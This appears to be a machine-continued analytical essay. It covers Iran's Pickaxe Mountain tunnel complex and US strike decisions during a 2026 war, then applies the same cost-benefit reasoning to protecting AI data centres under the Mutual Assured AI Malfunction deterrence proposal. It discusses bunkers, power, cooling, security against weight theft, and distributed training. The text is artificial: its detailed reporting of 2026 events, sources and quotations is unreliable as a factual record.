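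For the United States, p was high enough for a strike, but only with weapons that very few forces have. The B-2 was the only aircraft able to drop the GBU-57 in combat, and each B-2 carries two. The attack used more than a third of the Air Force's 19 B-2s, not counting the decoys. Fordow alone took 12 of the 14 GBU-57s dropped that night. The War Zone describes the remaining stock as very small, and the Pentagon moved to buy replacements. Repeating the attack on several sites like Fordow would have been difficult even if every bomb had worked.

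Retaliation turned out to be the smaller part of C. On 23 June Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning, and killed nobody. A ceasefire followed within a day. American leaders could not have counted on such a mild response in 2012, when Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, had tens of thousands of rockets that could reach Israel. Israel did not badly weaken Hezbollah until late 2024. Although the rock protecting Fordow had not changed, C therefore fell between 2012 and 2025, partly because Hezbollah had become less of a threat to Israel.

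About thirteen and a half years passed between the first enrichment at Fordow and the strike. Burial explains only part of that delay. The 2015 deal stopped enrichment there for almost four years, and as late as March 2025 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran's supreme leader had not ordered a bomb, which made a strike less urgent. But if the plant had not been under a mountain, Israel could have destroyed it at any point in those years without waiting for an American president to decide. Iran used the delay to start digging deeper tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz.

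## Iran's deeper tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La in Persian, rises about two kilometres south of Iran's enrichment complex at Natanz. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a surface building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security blames Israeli sabotage. Iran announced it would put the replacement underground, and digging began late that year. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) says the new plant was meant to make several thousand advanced centrifuges a year.

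In *Trump's Threat To Strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain Bunker's "Front Door"* (The War Zone), Trevithick (2026) calls the construction a clear response to American threats. That may be true of the more recent work, but Iran made the original decision to build within months of the sabotage, and that decision looks more like a response to an attack that had already succeeded.

Iran may intend the halls for more than assembly. Albright (2026), in *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain*, judges that they could hold a plant able to make weapon-grade uranium, and probably workshops for shaping the metal into bomb parts. The same security wall surrounds older tunnels, dug in 2007, whose purpose Iran has never explained.

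### The depth and the entrances

Nobody outside Iran knows how deep the halls are. The usual figure of 80 to 100 metres comes from the James Martin Center, an American non-proliferation institute, which estimated it from satellite data and the size of the heaps of excavated rock. UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*, an Associated Press story, reports this estimate and adds that Albright's institute thought the tunnels could go deeper. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from a Washington think tank, points out that a tunnel produces much the same volume of rock whether it runs upward, downward or level, so the heaps show how much rock was dug out but not how deep the tunnels are.

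The Irish Times' *Suspected Iranian nuclear site may be beyond Trump’s reach* (2026) puts the chambers about 2,000 feet (610 metres) deeper than Fordow's and attributes the figure to the Institute. This much larger figure is probably a mistake, perhaps from a garbled comparison of the two mountains' heights.

If the halls are 80 to 100 metres down, they are at most slightly deeper than Fordow's, which most estimates put at 80 to 90. Depth alone would then not be enough to protect Pickaxe Mountain, because American bombers struck Fordow through its ventilation shafts. The granite and the lack of a known shaft are greater obstacles to an attack.

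The tunnels have four entrances, two on the west side and two on the east. Iran has strengthened them in stages:

- By September 2025 it had stabilised three of the four and was starting on the last, where water kept running out of the tunnel, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*.
- By February 2026, with another attack looking likely, it had fortified two entrances, as Delrue (2026), in *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*, reports.
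- In April, after the war had begun, it partly blocked the two eastern entrances with earth, according to Iran International's *Possible new defensive activity noted at Iran’s Pickaxe complex* (2026).
- By July the southern and eastern entrances were more heavily protected than they had been the previous September, CSIS found.

The passages behind the entrances also bend in a U, which stops a missile from flying straight down the tunnel and weakens any blast that gets inside. The earth slows vehicles and would force a raiding party to bring digging machinery.

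### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, after nuclear talks failed, the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and its armed forces. According to Patnaha's *We would absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain*, Iran struck back at Israel and at US-linked targets around the Middle East. In April an American F-15E went down in Iran, and the United States lost several more aircraft and helicopters while trying to rescue its crew.

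A ceasefire followed, and on 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum extending it, in which Iran promised to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, argues that any reasonable reading of this promise rules out more construction at nuclear sites. CSIS found that work at Pickaxe Mountain continued at a high rate, so Iran evidently read the promise differently.

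Fighting resumed in early July. Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, closed to all shipping, and the United States moved to restore its blockade of Iranian ports. By late November American air strikes had paused, but the blockade remained and ships were still in danger. On 26 November Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that two tankers had struck mines near Oman, and a British maritime agency reported that a projectile had hit another west of Dubai. The Pentagon had counted 23 American service members killed in the war, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026).

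These losses are part of C, the enforcement cost, for the war as a whole. They do much less to explain why the United States spared one site, because bombing one more tunnel complex would probably have added little to Iran's retaliation once Iran was already firing on ships and bases.

Iran has tried to deter a strike on Pickaxe Mountain with a separate threat. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Iran is rebuilding its nuclear program underground. Will Trump take it out?* reports that a senior adviser to the regime threatened to turn the whole region into hell if anyone struck the site. Iran had already attacked targets across the region even though no one had struck Pickaxe Mountain, so the threat would probably be a stronger deterrent during a ceasefire than in open war.

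### Why neither campaign hit the tunnels

There is no sign that either country bombed the tunnels. However, somebody, presumably Israel, struck a vehicle outside the site at the beginning of March 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that WHMI relays. Albright and colleagues also mention rumours of some other kind of attack in June 2025.

The simplest explanation for why the tunnels were not bombed is that they held nothing worth bombing. The Institute did not consider the site operational in June 2025 and thought this could be a key reason for leaving it alone. In July 2026 Albright wrote that his institute had recently heard that the site was spared in both wars because "nothing of sufficient value was inside it", as Trevithick reports. The other targets chosen in 2026 fit this explanation. Most of the enrichment plants were already in ruins, and the new strikes concentrated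 on places where Iran might turn uranium into a weapon, according to the Institute's analysis in The Jerusalem Post.

The site would also have been very hard to destroy, because the GBU-57 might not reach halls under solid granite. At Fordow, the planners had shafts to aim at and more than 15 years of study behind them. The Pickaxe Mountain site is only about six years old, and no public source shows whether it has shafts that a bomb could follow. Iran has seen how Fordow was attacked, which gives it strong reason to design any shafts there differently.

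An attacker could aim at shallower tunnels leading to the halls, but it would need to know their route under the mountain. The Pentagon has spent decades developing fuses that sense when a bomb has broken into an empty space, or count the floors it passes through. Such a fuse can set the bomb off at the right depth, but the attacker still has to know where the room is to aim the bomb at it.

Penetrators are also scarce, and the number left after the June 2025 strike is not public. TWZ's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* mentions a 2024 report that Boeing, the manufacturer, was expanding production, and says prototype work on a successor, the GBU-76/B, should last until the end of the 2028 fiscal year. A small stock makes every deep site safer. If 24 bombs were left (an invented number) and each site took 12, as Fordow did, the United States could attack only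 two sites. Iran has many underground sites, so bombs used on an empty one might be needed later for another.

The Pentagon was still looking for a better method. On 27 February, the day before the war began, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency announced an urgent contract to prepare a tunnel in New Mexico for a classified live-fire test. The tunnel is on a test range with large areas of undamaged granite. According to TWZ, CNN's sources connected the test to the need to hit Iran's deepest sites, but CNN could not establish whether the test took place.

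An easier option was to close the tunnel entrances. The United States did this at Isfahan in June 2025 with cruise missiles, and by July 2026 it was watching the tunnels there and was ready to hit anyone who tried to dig them out, as Trevithick describes. This method requires no penetrators or map of the interior, but it has to continue for as long as the contents matter. Each strike adds little risk during a war, but in peacetime any strike could start the war again.

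### The claim about the centrifuges

On 21 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported an Israeli intelligence finding that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain after the June 2025 war (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026, *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*). If correct, the finding would give the United States much more reason to attack. CSIS dates the move to autumn 2025.

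No independent source has confirmed the claim. CSIS examined six years of radar and optical images and said it could "neither refute nor substantiate" it. The site's roads had more traffic in 2026 than in any earlier year, but the vehicles CSIS could identify were construction vehicles, and security inside the perimeter had not increased. CSIS therefore doubted that Iran was enriching uranium there. The IAEA has asked for access and information. Iran has not let its inspectors in, even though its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2025 that satellite images could not settle what was happening there and that inspectors should come and look.

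Albright went further than CSIS. He called it "likely" that Iran had moved centrifuges into the site, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*. This fits his view that the site is not operating, because a half-built hall can store unconnected machines. Iran may well have had spare centrifuges to move, and the IAEA does not know how many it had built before the June 2025 war but never installed.

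Israel has an interest in a strike on the site, and Iran's foreign minister accuses it of making claims to justify one. That is a reason to want a second source, though the report may still be true. Stored centrifuges would be worth destroying because Iran's workshops for making new ones are in ruins, but a working plant would be a much more urgent target.

### The uranium and where it might be

Centrifuges at Pickaxe Mountain would be most dangerous if Iran used them to further enrich the uranium it already has, especially the 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is enough for roughly ten bombs. Before the war, Iran kept its enriched uranium at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA still believed as of 19 November 2025 that none of it had left those three sites, although Iran could have moved it around within them.

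The Institute and others think much of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is in the tunnels at Isfahan. In autumn 2025 Iran rebuilt the northern entrance there with two thick, angled barriers to stop a cruise missile from flying straight in. By February 2026 it had buried all three entrances. Some of the uranium from Natanz may be in the 2007 tunnels beside Pickaxe Mountain. A satellite photographed a truck leaving that area on 18 June 2025, four days before the American strike. Iran later covered the tunnel entrances with concrete slabs and soil, but neither observation shows what is inside.

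Moving uranium from one store to several is an effective form of dispersal because each part is useful without the others. Ten bombs' worth could be split into ten lots of about 44 kilograms, each enough for one bomb. If Iran hid the lots separately and an attacker had a 0.9 chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The attacker would also have to find every lot, and in 1991 the coalition failed to find all of Iraq's plants. Collapsing a tunnel onto uranium cylinders only delays Iran, which can dig them out again.

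But if the IAEA is right, Iran has made little progress with this. Any truck that goes to the Isfahan tunnels risks attack, and the earth over the entrances keeps out both Iranians and commandos.

Dispersal also stops helping when Iran wants to use the uranium. To make a bomb, it would have to bring some of the material to working centrifuges and then to a workshop that could turn the gas into metal. The 2025 strikes destroyed the known workshops at Isfahan, and Pickaxe Mountain is a natural place to combine these steps. But Albright and colleagues noted in September 2025 that if Iran gathered what it had left in a closely watched mountain, it would expose its most valuable assets to attack while digging them out and moving them. The alternative was to build up new equipment slowly and risk sabotage by foreign suppliers.

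### Trump's threats, July to November

President Trump began threatening the site by name soon after the fighting resumed. On 13 July he told the radio host Hugh Hewitt, "We're going to take out Pickaxe Mountain. Tell the Iranians to be ready," Reuters (2026) reported. In the same interview he said the United States saw no activity there, and spoke of a shot at the "front door". On 21 July, the day of the Wall Street Journal report, he said American forces would hit the area "pretty soon, and very heavily" (Associated Press, *Trump says U.S. will hit area of Iran's Pickaxe Mountain 'very heavily'*, 2026).

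In September Trump said that the United States might strike very soon, and that somebody had told him of "a little movement at the site". The News International's *US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, says Trump* (2026) reports that he said "We may have to go there" in an interview on 15 October, in which he also ruled out using a nuclear weapon in the war. He made a similar remark on 10 November.

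On 26 November, after his Thanksgiving calls to American troops, he said, "If we did anything, we would absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain." He added that "we haven't seen any real activity there" (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*). Qatar and Pakistan were still passing proposals between the two sides. On 29 November an American aircraft destroyed an Iranian sea drone that was trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz (The Times of Israel, 2026, *US forces strike Iranian drone attempting to drop sea mines*). No strike on the mountain had been reported by 2 December.

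By November, Trump had made his July promise conditional on an American decision to resume bombing. He did not publicly say what Iran would have to do, or stop doing, to keep the site safe. In his warning about Tarhuna, Perry at least named a step Libya could avoid, which was opening the plant. Trump's remarks about activity suggest a similar limit, under which Iran may build at Pickaxe Mountain but not operate it. Iran had not clearly crossed that limit by November, but if Trump meant that the site should not exist, Iran had been crossing his line for months without being punished.

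The president's remark that he saw no activity is consistent with the busy roads in the satellite images if he meant nuclear work and not construction. But he would also have reason to say this if he had concluded that his bombs could not destroy the halls.

### Out of reach, or not worth hitting

One reading of these events is that Iran has made the site so hard to attack that the American threat no longer works. The United States has repeatedly named it as a target but has not attacked it, even during weeks when it was bombing other parts of Iran and could have added a raid with relatively little extra effort. Trump has talked about the site's front door rather than its underground halls. CSIS thinks the United States has hesitated to use bunker-busting bombs on Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan probably out of operational caution.

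The other explanation is that the United States saw no reason to strike an idle site. The best evidence is that it did not even close the entrances, which its missiles could have done despite the granite over the tunnels. Washington may have preferred to keep watching and save its weapons for targets that mattered more at the time.

The two readings may apply to different stages of the site's life. Suppose, in invented numbers, that p and V change as follows:

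| State of the site | p | V | p × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels under construction | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Tunnels finished but empty | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
| Plant enriching uranium | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |

If a strike costs 40, it is never worthwhile for the attacker. An early strike would destroy only empty tunnels, and a later one would probably fail. By building the protection before moving in the equipment, Iran avoids a period in which a valuable plant is exposed. In open war, when one more raid might add only 15 to the cost, a strike becomes worthwhile once the plant is running, so Iran would do better to start the plant during a ceasefire. A working plant also needs electricity and fresh air, which could give an attacker new weak points and raise p again.

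Public evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that the United States held back from attacking Pickaxe Mountain in both wars more because there was nothing valuable inside than because of the rock protecting it. The rock would matter much more if Iran started enriching uranium there, and the United States might then have little time to act. If Iran installed a plant the size of Fordow's and brought the uranium to it, enrichment might take only about three weeks. The United States would have to notice within days, without inspectors inside, and would still need a way to reach the halls.

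## Burying and defending an AI data centre

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would make data centres targets, much as Iran's enrichment plants already are. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is about AI that would far exceed human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had such a system, it might be able to disarm its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons. The three therefore expect capable states to sabotage a rival's project before it gets that far, and they propose ways to make this threat more orderly.

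Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would first spy on an AI project, then sabotage it covertly, then attack its computers openly, and fire missiles at the data centres only if all that failed. The name copies Mutual Assured Destruction, but MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

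They would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and build their successors without human researchers. They also think a line can work without being exact. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

No government appears to have publicly declared a red line against another state's AI project. In Washington, the idea has got as far as a think-tank report, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. The report recommends a scenario exercise to rehearse when Washington might step in against a Chinese AGI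 project and what it would do. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

The press concentrated on the possibility of bombing, though neither recommendation calls for it. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes discusses sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, then describes missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. An editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, called such talk indistinguishable from terrorism and warned that it could start a war between two nuclear powers. Stokes was urging officials to study the option, which is very different from a government threatening to use it.

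### How long a bunker would take

If a government did make the threat, the target could try to put its computers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this would be difficult because the most advanced data centres are so large and give off so much heat. Proponents of MAIM argue that burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be hard, there would be little room to expand, and a rival could attack during construction.

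On that estimate, a data centre that takes 18 months to build on the surface would take four and a half to seven and a half years underground. Some developers build faster. Elon Musk's xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, though it started with an existing factory. Work on a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024, and the first racks of chips arrived about a year later. A 12-month build would take three to five years underground.

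Iran's tunnels provide a rough check on the estimate of 54 to 90 months. Fordow took about five years from the start of work to the first enrichment, and Pickaxe Mountain was still under construction six years after digging began. Both times fall within the range, but neither site is a close match for a data centre. Iran was under sanctions and dug Fordow in secret, which probably slowed the work. A large data centre would need much bigger halls than Fordow's.

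A government could avoid most of the digging by using an old mine. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway occupies a former olivine mine and cools its computers with water from a fjord. Its operator has advertised room for about 200 megawatts, which is a lot for an underground site but only a fraction of what the largest AI campuses draw. But a mine's layout is often on public record, which would save an attacker some of the work that took American analysts 15 years at Fordow.

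Cost is a weaker objection to burying a data centre than delay. Suppose the halls need a million cubic metres, enough for 125,000 square metres of floor with eight-metre ceilings. At $1,000 per cubic metre, a made-up figure that is probably too high, digging them out would cost $1 billion. A large AI campus costs tens of billions, most of it for chips. A total of several hundred billion dollars must therefore be mostly for computers and power equipment, which the target would have to buy for a surface site too.

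The danger during construction also depends on whether the rival would attack a site that is still being dug. In the earlier example, a rival needed 12 months to notice a tunnel, decide what to do and assemble its forces. That would leave it six months to strike before an 18-month surface build opened, and 42 to 78 months before a buried one did. But the United States didn't bomb the digging at Tarhuna or Fordow, and by early December 2026 it had not bombed Pickaxe Mountain either. Attacking an unfinished data centre would be even harder to justify, because the owner could plausibly say it was for ordinary commercial use.

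### Getting the heat out and the power in

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a one-megawatt data centre has to get rid of a million joules every second. Warming a cubic metre of air by 10°C absorbs about 12,000 joules. Cooling one megawatt this way takes around 83 cubic metres of air a second, and a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) takes 83,000. If the air moved at 10 metres a second, the ventilation shafts would need a combined opening of more than 8,000 square metres, which is larger than a football pitch and would give an attacker an easy way in.

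Water carries heat far better. A litre warmed by 10°C absorbs about 42,000 joules, so each megawatt needs 24 litres a second and a gigawatt needs 24 cubic metres a second, the flow of a small river. At three metres a second, that would fit through one tunnel a little over three metres wide, with another for the return. Carrying the heat out of the mountain is therefore easier than disposing of it outside. A site beside a cold sea or a large river can do that with little equipment on the surface. Elsewhere, the owner would need fields of fans or cooling towers. Towers that removed all the heat by evaporation would use about 35,000 litres of water per megawatt every day.

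The bunker also couldn't stay sealed for long during an attack. Even if it drew only 100 megawatts and was cooled with cold water stored inside the mountain, it would use about 100,000 cubic metres a day, or some 40 Olympic swimming pools, assuming the water warmed by 20°C.

The electricity supply is harder to protect. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs high-voltage lines and large transformers, or a power station next door. Diesel generators could replace them for a while, but they would burn roughly 600,000 litres of fuel a day, or 20 road tankers, to supply 100 megawatts. They would also need a supply of air and an outlet for their exhaust.

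An attacker could therefore stop a buried data centre without a weapon like the GBU-57 penetrator, by aiming ordinary missiles at its transformers and pumps. But this would do much less lasting damage than hitting the computers. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during a training run, so in a power cut they might lose only hours of work, plus the time it takes to restore supply. That could take a long time, because manufacturers often need two years or more to deliver the largest transformers, but a careful owner could keep spares underground.

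Burying the computers lowers p, the chance of success, for a strike that destroys the chips but leaves it high for one that interrupts the project. In the inequality p × V > C, V is then the value of the interruption. Suppose stopping the project for good is worth 100 to the rival and a three-month stoppage is worth 8. If C is 40 for an attack in peacetime, the rival won't cut the power. If the two countries are already at war and C is 5 for another raid, it will, and it may have to do so repeatedly. The United States faced a similar task with the tunnels it closed at Isfahan.

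The depth a bunker needs depends on who is threatening it. A Chinese data centre facing American bombers would need at least as much rock as Fordow. An American data centre could enter a "zone of immunity" against missiles with much less concrete, or perhaps none, because its rival would have few, if any, known conventional weapons able to hit the middle of the United States. Hackers and infiltrators would be a greater threat to it.

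### What the finished bunker would hold

In 2024 Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, said it would release a new generation every year instead of about every two. At that pace, four to seven generations would appear during a build of 54 to 90 months, compared with one during an 18-month build. The leading developers release new models every few months, so the system that prompted the bunker would be long out of date by the time the bunker opened.

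Builders install the computers last, so the bunker could still open with new chips, but they have to design its power supply and cooling years in advance. A rack of Nvidia's best chips drew roughly 40 kilowatts in 2022. The version it announced in 2024 draws about 120 and needs liquid cooling. Widening the tunnels for pipes and cables after the halls are finished would be slow, so the owner would have to guess what chips would need five years later, or build everything much larger than necessary.

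Size is a bigger handicap. Suppose the bunker is designed to match the power of the largest surface campus at the time, and the power of the largest campuses then doubles every year. The largest campus would be about 23 times the size of the bunker after 54 months and about 180 times after 90 months. If power doubled every two years instead, the largest campus would still be about 5 to 13 times the size of the bunker over the same periods. Growth at either rate may not last that long, but the bunker falls well behind unless growth slows sharply.

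A small bunker could still be useful if the project needed protection only at the end. Iran did most of its enrichment at larger plants and could have done the final stage in a small hall at Fordow. An AI developer could likewise train a model on the surface and run it underground. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in under half an hour. Satellites could spot trucks carrying uranium to a bunker, but they couldn't see this transfer.

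Whether burying a data centre would get an intelligence recursion past a red line depends on how much computing the recursion needs. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation, and those systems would have to run many experiments. A 50-megawatt bunker might be too slow for that, at least while rivals with far larger campuses were doing similar work. But nobody has run a complete recursion, so no one knows how much computing it requires. If much of the progress came from better algorithms instead of more chips, a modest underground site could be enough, and MAIM's argument about size would be much weaker.

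### Faster defences

Air defences can arrive in weeks if the government has some to spare. They make an attack more expensive but rarely rule it out. If the defences stop 90 per cent of incoming missiles and the attacker needs two hits on the transformers, 20 missiles give it about a 61 per cent chance of success, and 40 give it about 92 per cent. Doubling the salvo is expensive, but a major power could afford it.

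Larger salvos also make it impossible for the attacker to hide its role. One explosion at a substation could be an accident or sabotage, but it would be obvious who had fired 40 missiles. Air defence therefore adds to the political part of C as well as the military part.

Spare power equipment lowers V by shortening the interruption after a hit, though it doesn't prevent the hit. If replacing a transformer takes two years and connecting a spare takes two weeks, having the spare cuts the time a successful strike gains the attacker to about a fiftieth. For most projects, spares would probably be the cheapest protection against missiles, and an owner could justify them as insurance against storms.

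Security against hackers and insiders has to prevent both theft of a model's weights and sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, damaging the cooling or making the chips fail. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". Wildeford and Delaney, who criticise MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, agree on this point and think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

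Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, gives two reasons for the weakness. Many American AI companies are young and have little experience of sophisticated espionage, and their business often depends on giving enormous numbers of customers access to their technology. A company could train its best model in an isolated building with a small, vetted staff, but to sell the model it would then have to give customers access to it.

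A 2024 RAND report set out five levels of security for protecting model weights. The third is meant to keep out criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. The fifth is meant to withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states, and RAND thought no developer could reach it without government help. Keeping systems off the internet would not be enough on its own. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet.

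Still, an owner can improve security at an existing data centre while it keeps running. Strict security does slow researchers down, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja say that fixing all these weaknesses soon would greatly reduce competitiveness. The delay would probably be shorter than the years needed to build a bunker.

### When only missiles are left

Strong computer security could have a dangerous side effect. MAIM depends on a rival having several ways to interfere before it resorts to missiles. If the project keeps out hackers and infiltrators, the rival has to choose between accepting the project and bombing it. These invented numbers, with V at 100, illustrate the choice:

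| Option | p | C | p × V − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack against ordinary security | 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| Cyberattack against strong security | 0.05 | 10 | −5 |
| Missile strike | 0.8 | 70 | 10 |

With ordinary security, the rival prefers a cyberattack because it gains much more from one than from a missile strike. Once security improves, the cyberattack is no longer worthwhile but the missile strike still is, so the project is safer from hackers but more likely to be bombed. If the missile strike cost 90 instead of 70, the same improvement in security would deter both attacks. The target has to guess which of these situations it is in, and a wrong guess could start a war.

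The rival would also lose a way of sending warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja say that when other communication has failed, an early act of sabotage can signal to the target that it has crossed a line. A cyberattack that ruins a week's work sends this signal without killing anyone. One that fails at the outer defences may go unnoticed among the thousands of ordinary attacks any large company receives, so the target might get no clear warning before a missile strike.

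Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the lower steps are as safe as this argument assumes. They point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might be risking nuclear war even by hacking an American project. That would raise the cyberattack's cost in the table well above 10. They think China's leaders might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American policy as evidence that a vague threat can deter. If the policy does deter, it should also discourage the cyberattacks that MAIM relies on, at least when the target is the United States.

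Speed could remove the lower steps as well. Hendrycks and Khoja report an argument by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, that a recursion might take only days or weeks. A rival would then have no time to try hacking first and see whether it worked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, likewise expects that China would probably have time to notice and respond if progress took months or years, but that a sudden breakthrough could take it by surprise. There are no past cases that could settle the question. If Abecassis is right, a state that took the threat seriously would have to prepare its missiles in advance, and strong security would add to the pressure to use them early.

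States also have a good reason to want strong security whatever it does to deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls on states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which they can't do if the weights are easy to steal. MAIM would fit best with something like RAND's third security level, which stops criminals but not a superpower. That standard is awkward to aim for because it means leaving weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could find, and criminals might find them too.

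A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article says that stealing weights is arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. A rival that can copy the leading model has less need to destroy it. Better security would also prevent this copying.

### Whether hardening would pay

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM and instead harden its AI projects, hide their progress, and promise massive retaliation against any attacker. They admit that this is risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would keep open the chance of an American victory. Even imperfect hardening could deter an attack, because a rival might not start a war over a strike it expected to fail.

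Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening would cost the target a great deal even if no attack came, leaving it less to spend on research. They also describe an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that MAIM gives a determined state little reason to stop. The state loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

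Suppose the target would gain 50 if its project succeeded and lose only the 20 it had already spent if an attack succeeded. It then gains on average from continuing as long as the chance of a successful attack is below 71 per cent. The threat of attack is a much weaker deterrent here than in the earlier example, where an attack left the target 100 worse off and the limit was 33 per cent. If hardening costs another 20, whether or not an attack comes, the limit falls from 71 to 43 per cent. Hardening is therefore worth the money only if it cuts the chance of a successful attack by at least 29 percentage points.

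Spare transformers and better computer security could be worth their price on this basis, particularly for a project that has little of either. A bunker is a much worse investment. It takes years as well as money to build, and a rival that stayed on the surface could win the race before the bunker opened. A state might still choose one if it expected a long contest or didn't think it could win by speed.

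Hendrycks and Khoja also think that hardening would reveal a project's aims. They say that if a state ignored requests for transparency and protected its project through several rounds of sabotage, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could consider harsher measures. This argument is more convincing for bunkers than for computer security. Suppose other governments think there is a 30 per cent chance that a project is a bid for dominance. If nine in ten such bids and six in ten innocent projects would invest in strong computer security, seeing that security should raise the estimate only to 39 per cent. If nine in ten bids but only one in ten innocent projects would move under a mountain, seeing a bunker should raise it from 30 to 79 per cent.

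Even a bunker could have a defensive purpose, as Iran claimed for its protected sites. A state facing a declared MAIM threat could say the same about its buried data centres. The threat would give it an innocent reason to bury them, so its rivals could infer less about its intentions from the digging.

The hardening needed to defeat the threat depends above all on V, the value the rival places on stopping the project. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to see a rival's superintelligence as a danger to their survival, in which case they would attack even with poor odds. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. Wildeford and Delaney add that leaders may not recognise the danger in time, or may never be sure enough of it to risk a war. On that view, V could stay low until late in the project, and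 a few air-defence batteries and a well-guarded network might be enough to deter a rival.

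## Spreading an AI project over many sites

Digging a bunker takes years, but a developer that already owns several data centres can spread its work over them much sooner. Iraq did something similar after 1981, when it replaced one reactor with several secret plants. Spreading the work protects a project only if the sites can do one another's work. Until recently, the sites in an AI training run could not do this, because every chip had to keep pace with all the others.

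### Why training has favoured one place

A model learns from its data in batches. For each batch, the chips calculate a small correction to every weight and apply it. Each round is called a step, and a large run can have hundreds of thousands of them. The simplest way to share the work is to give each group of chips a copy of the model and part of the batch. The groups then average their corrections to keep the copies identical, so no group can start the next step until the slowest one has sent its corrections.

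Short, very fast cables make this exchange quick inside a data centre, but between data centres it can take much longer than the computing. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the correction to each weight takes up two bytes. A full set of corrections is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the computing for each step takes 5 seconds, two sites joined by that link would spend 97 per cent of their time waiting. If they exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, they would compute for 2,500 seconds and then wait for 160, so waiting would take up about 6 per cent of their time.

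### Training with fewer exchanges

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a method in 2023 that makes these rare exchanges work. They called it DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication", and it repeats three steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
2. After a set number of steps, each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find out how far its training has moved the model.
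3. The sites average these differences, adjust the shared model accordingly and start again from the result.

For example, if a weight starts at 1.00 and ends up at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another, the average change is a drop of 0.08, so plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.92. DiLoCo also adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum, which greatly improves the finished model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that sites using DiLoCo can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

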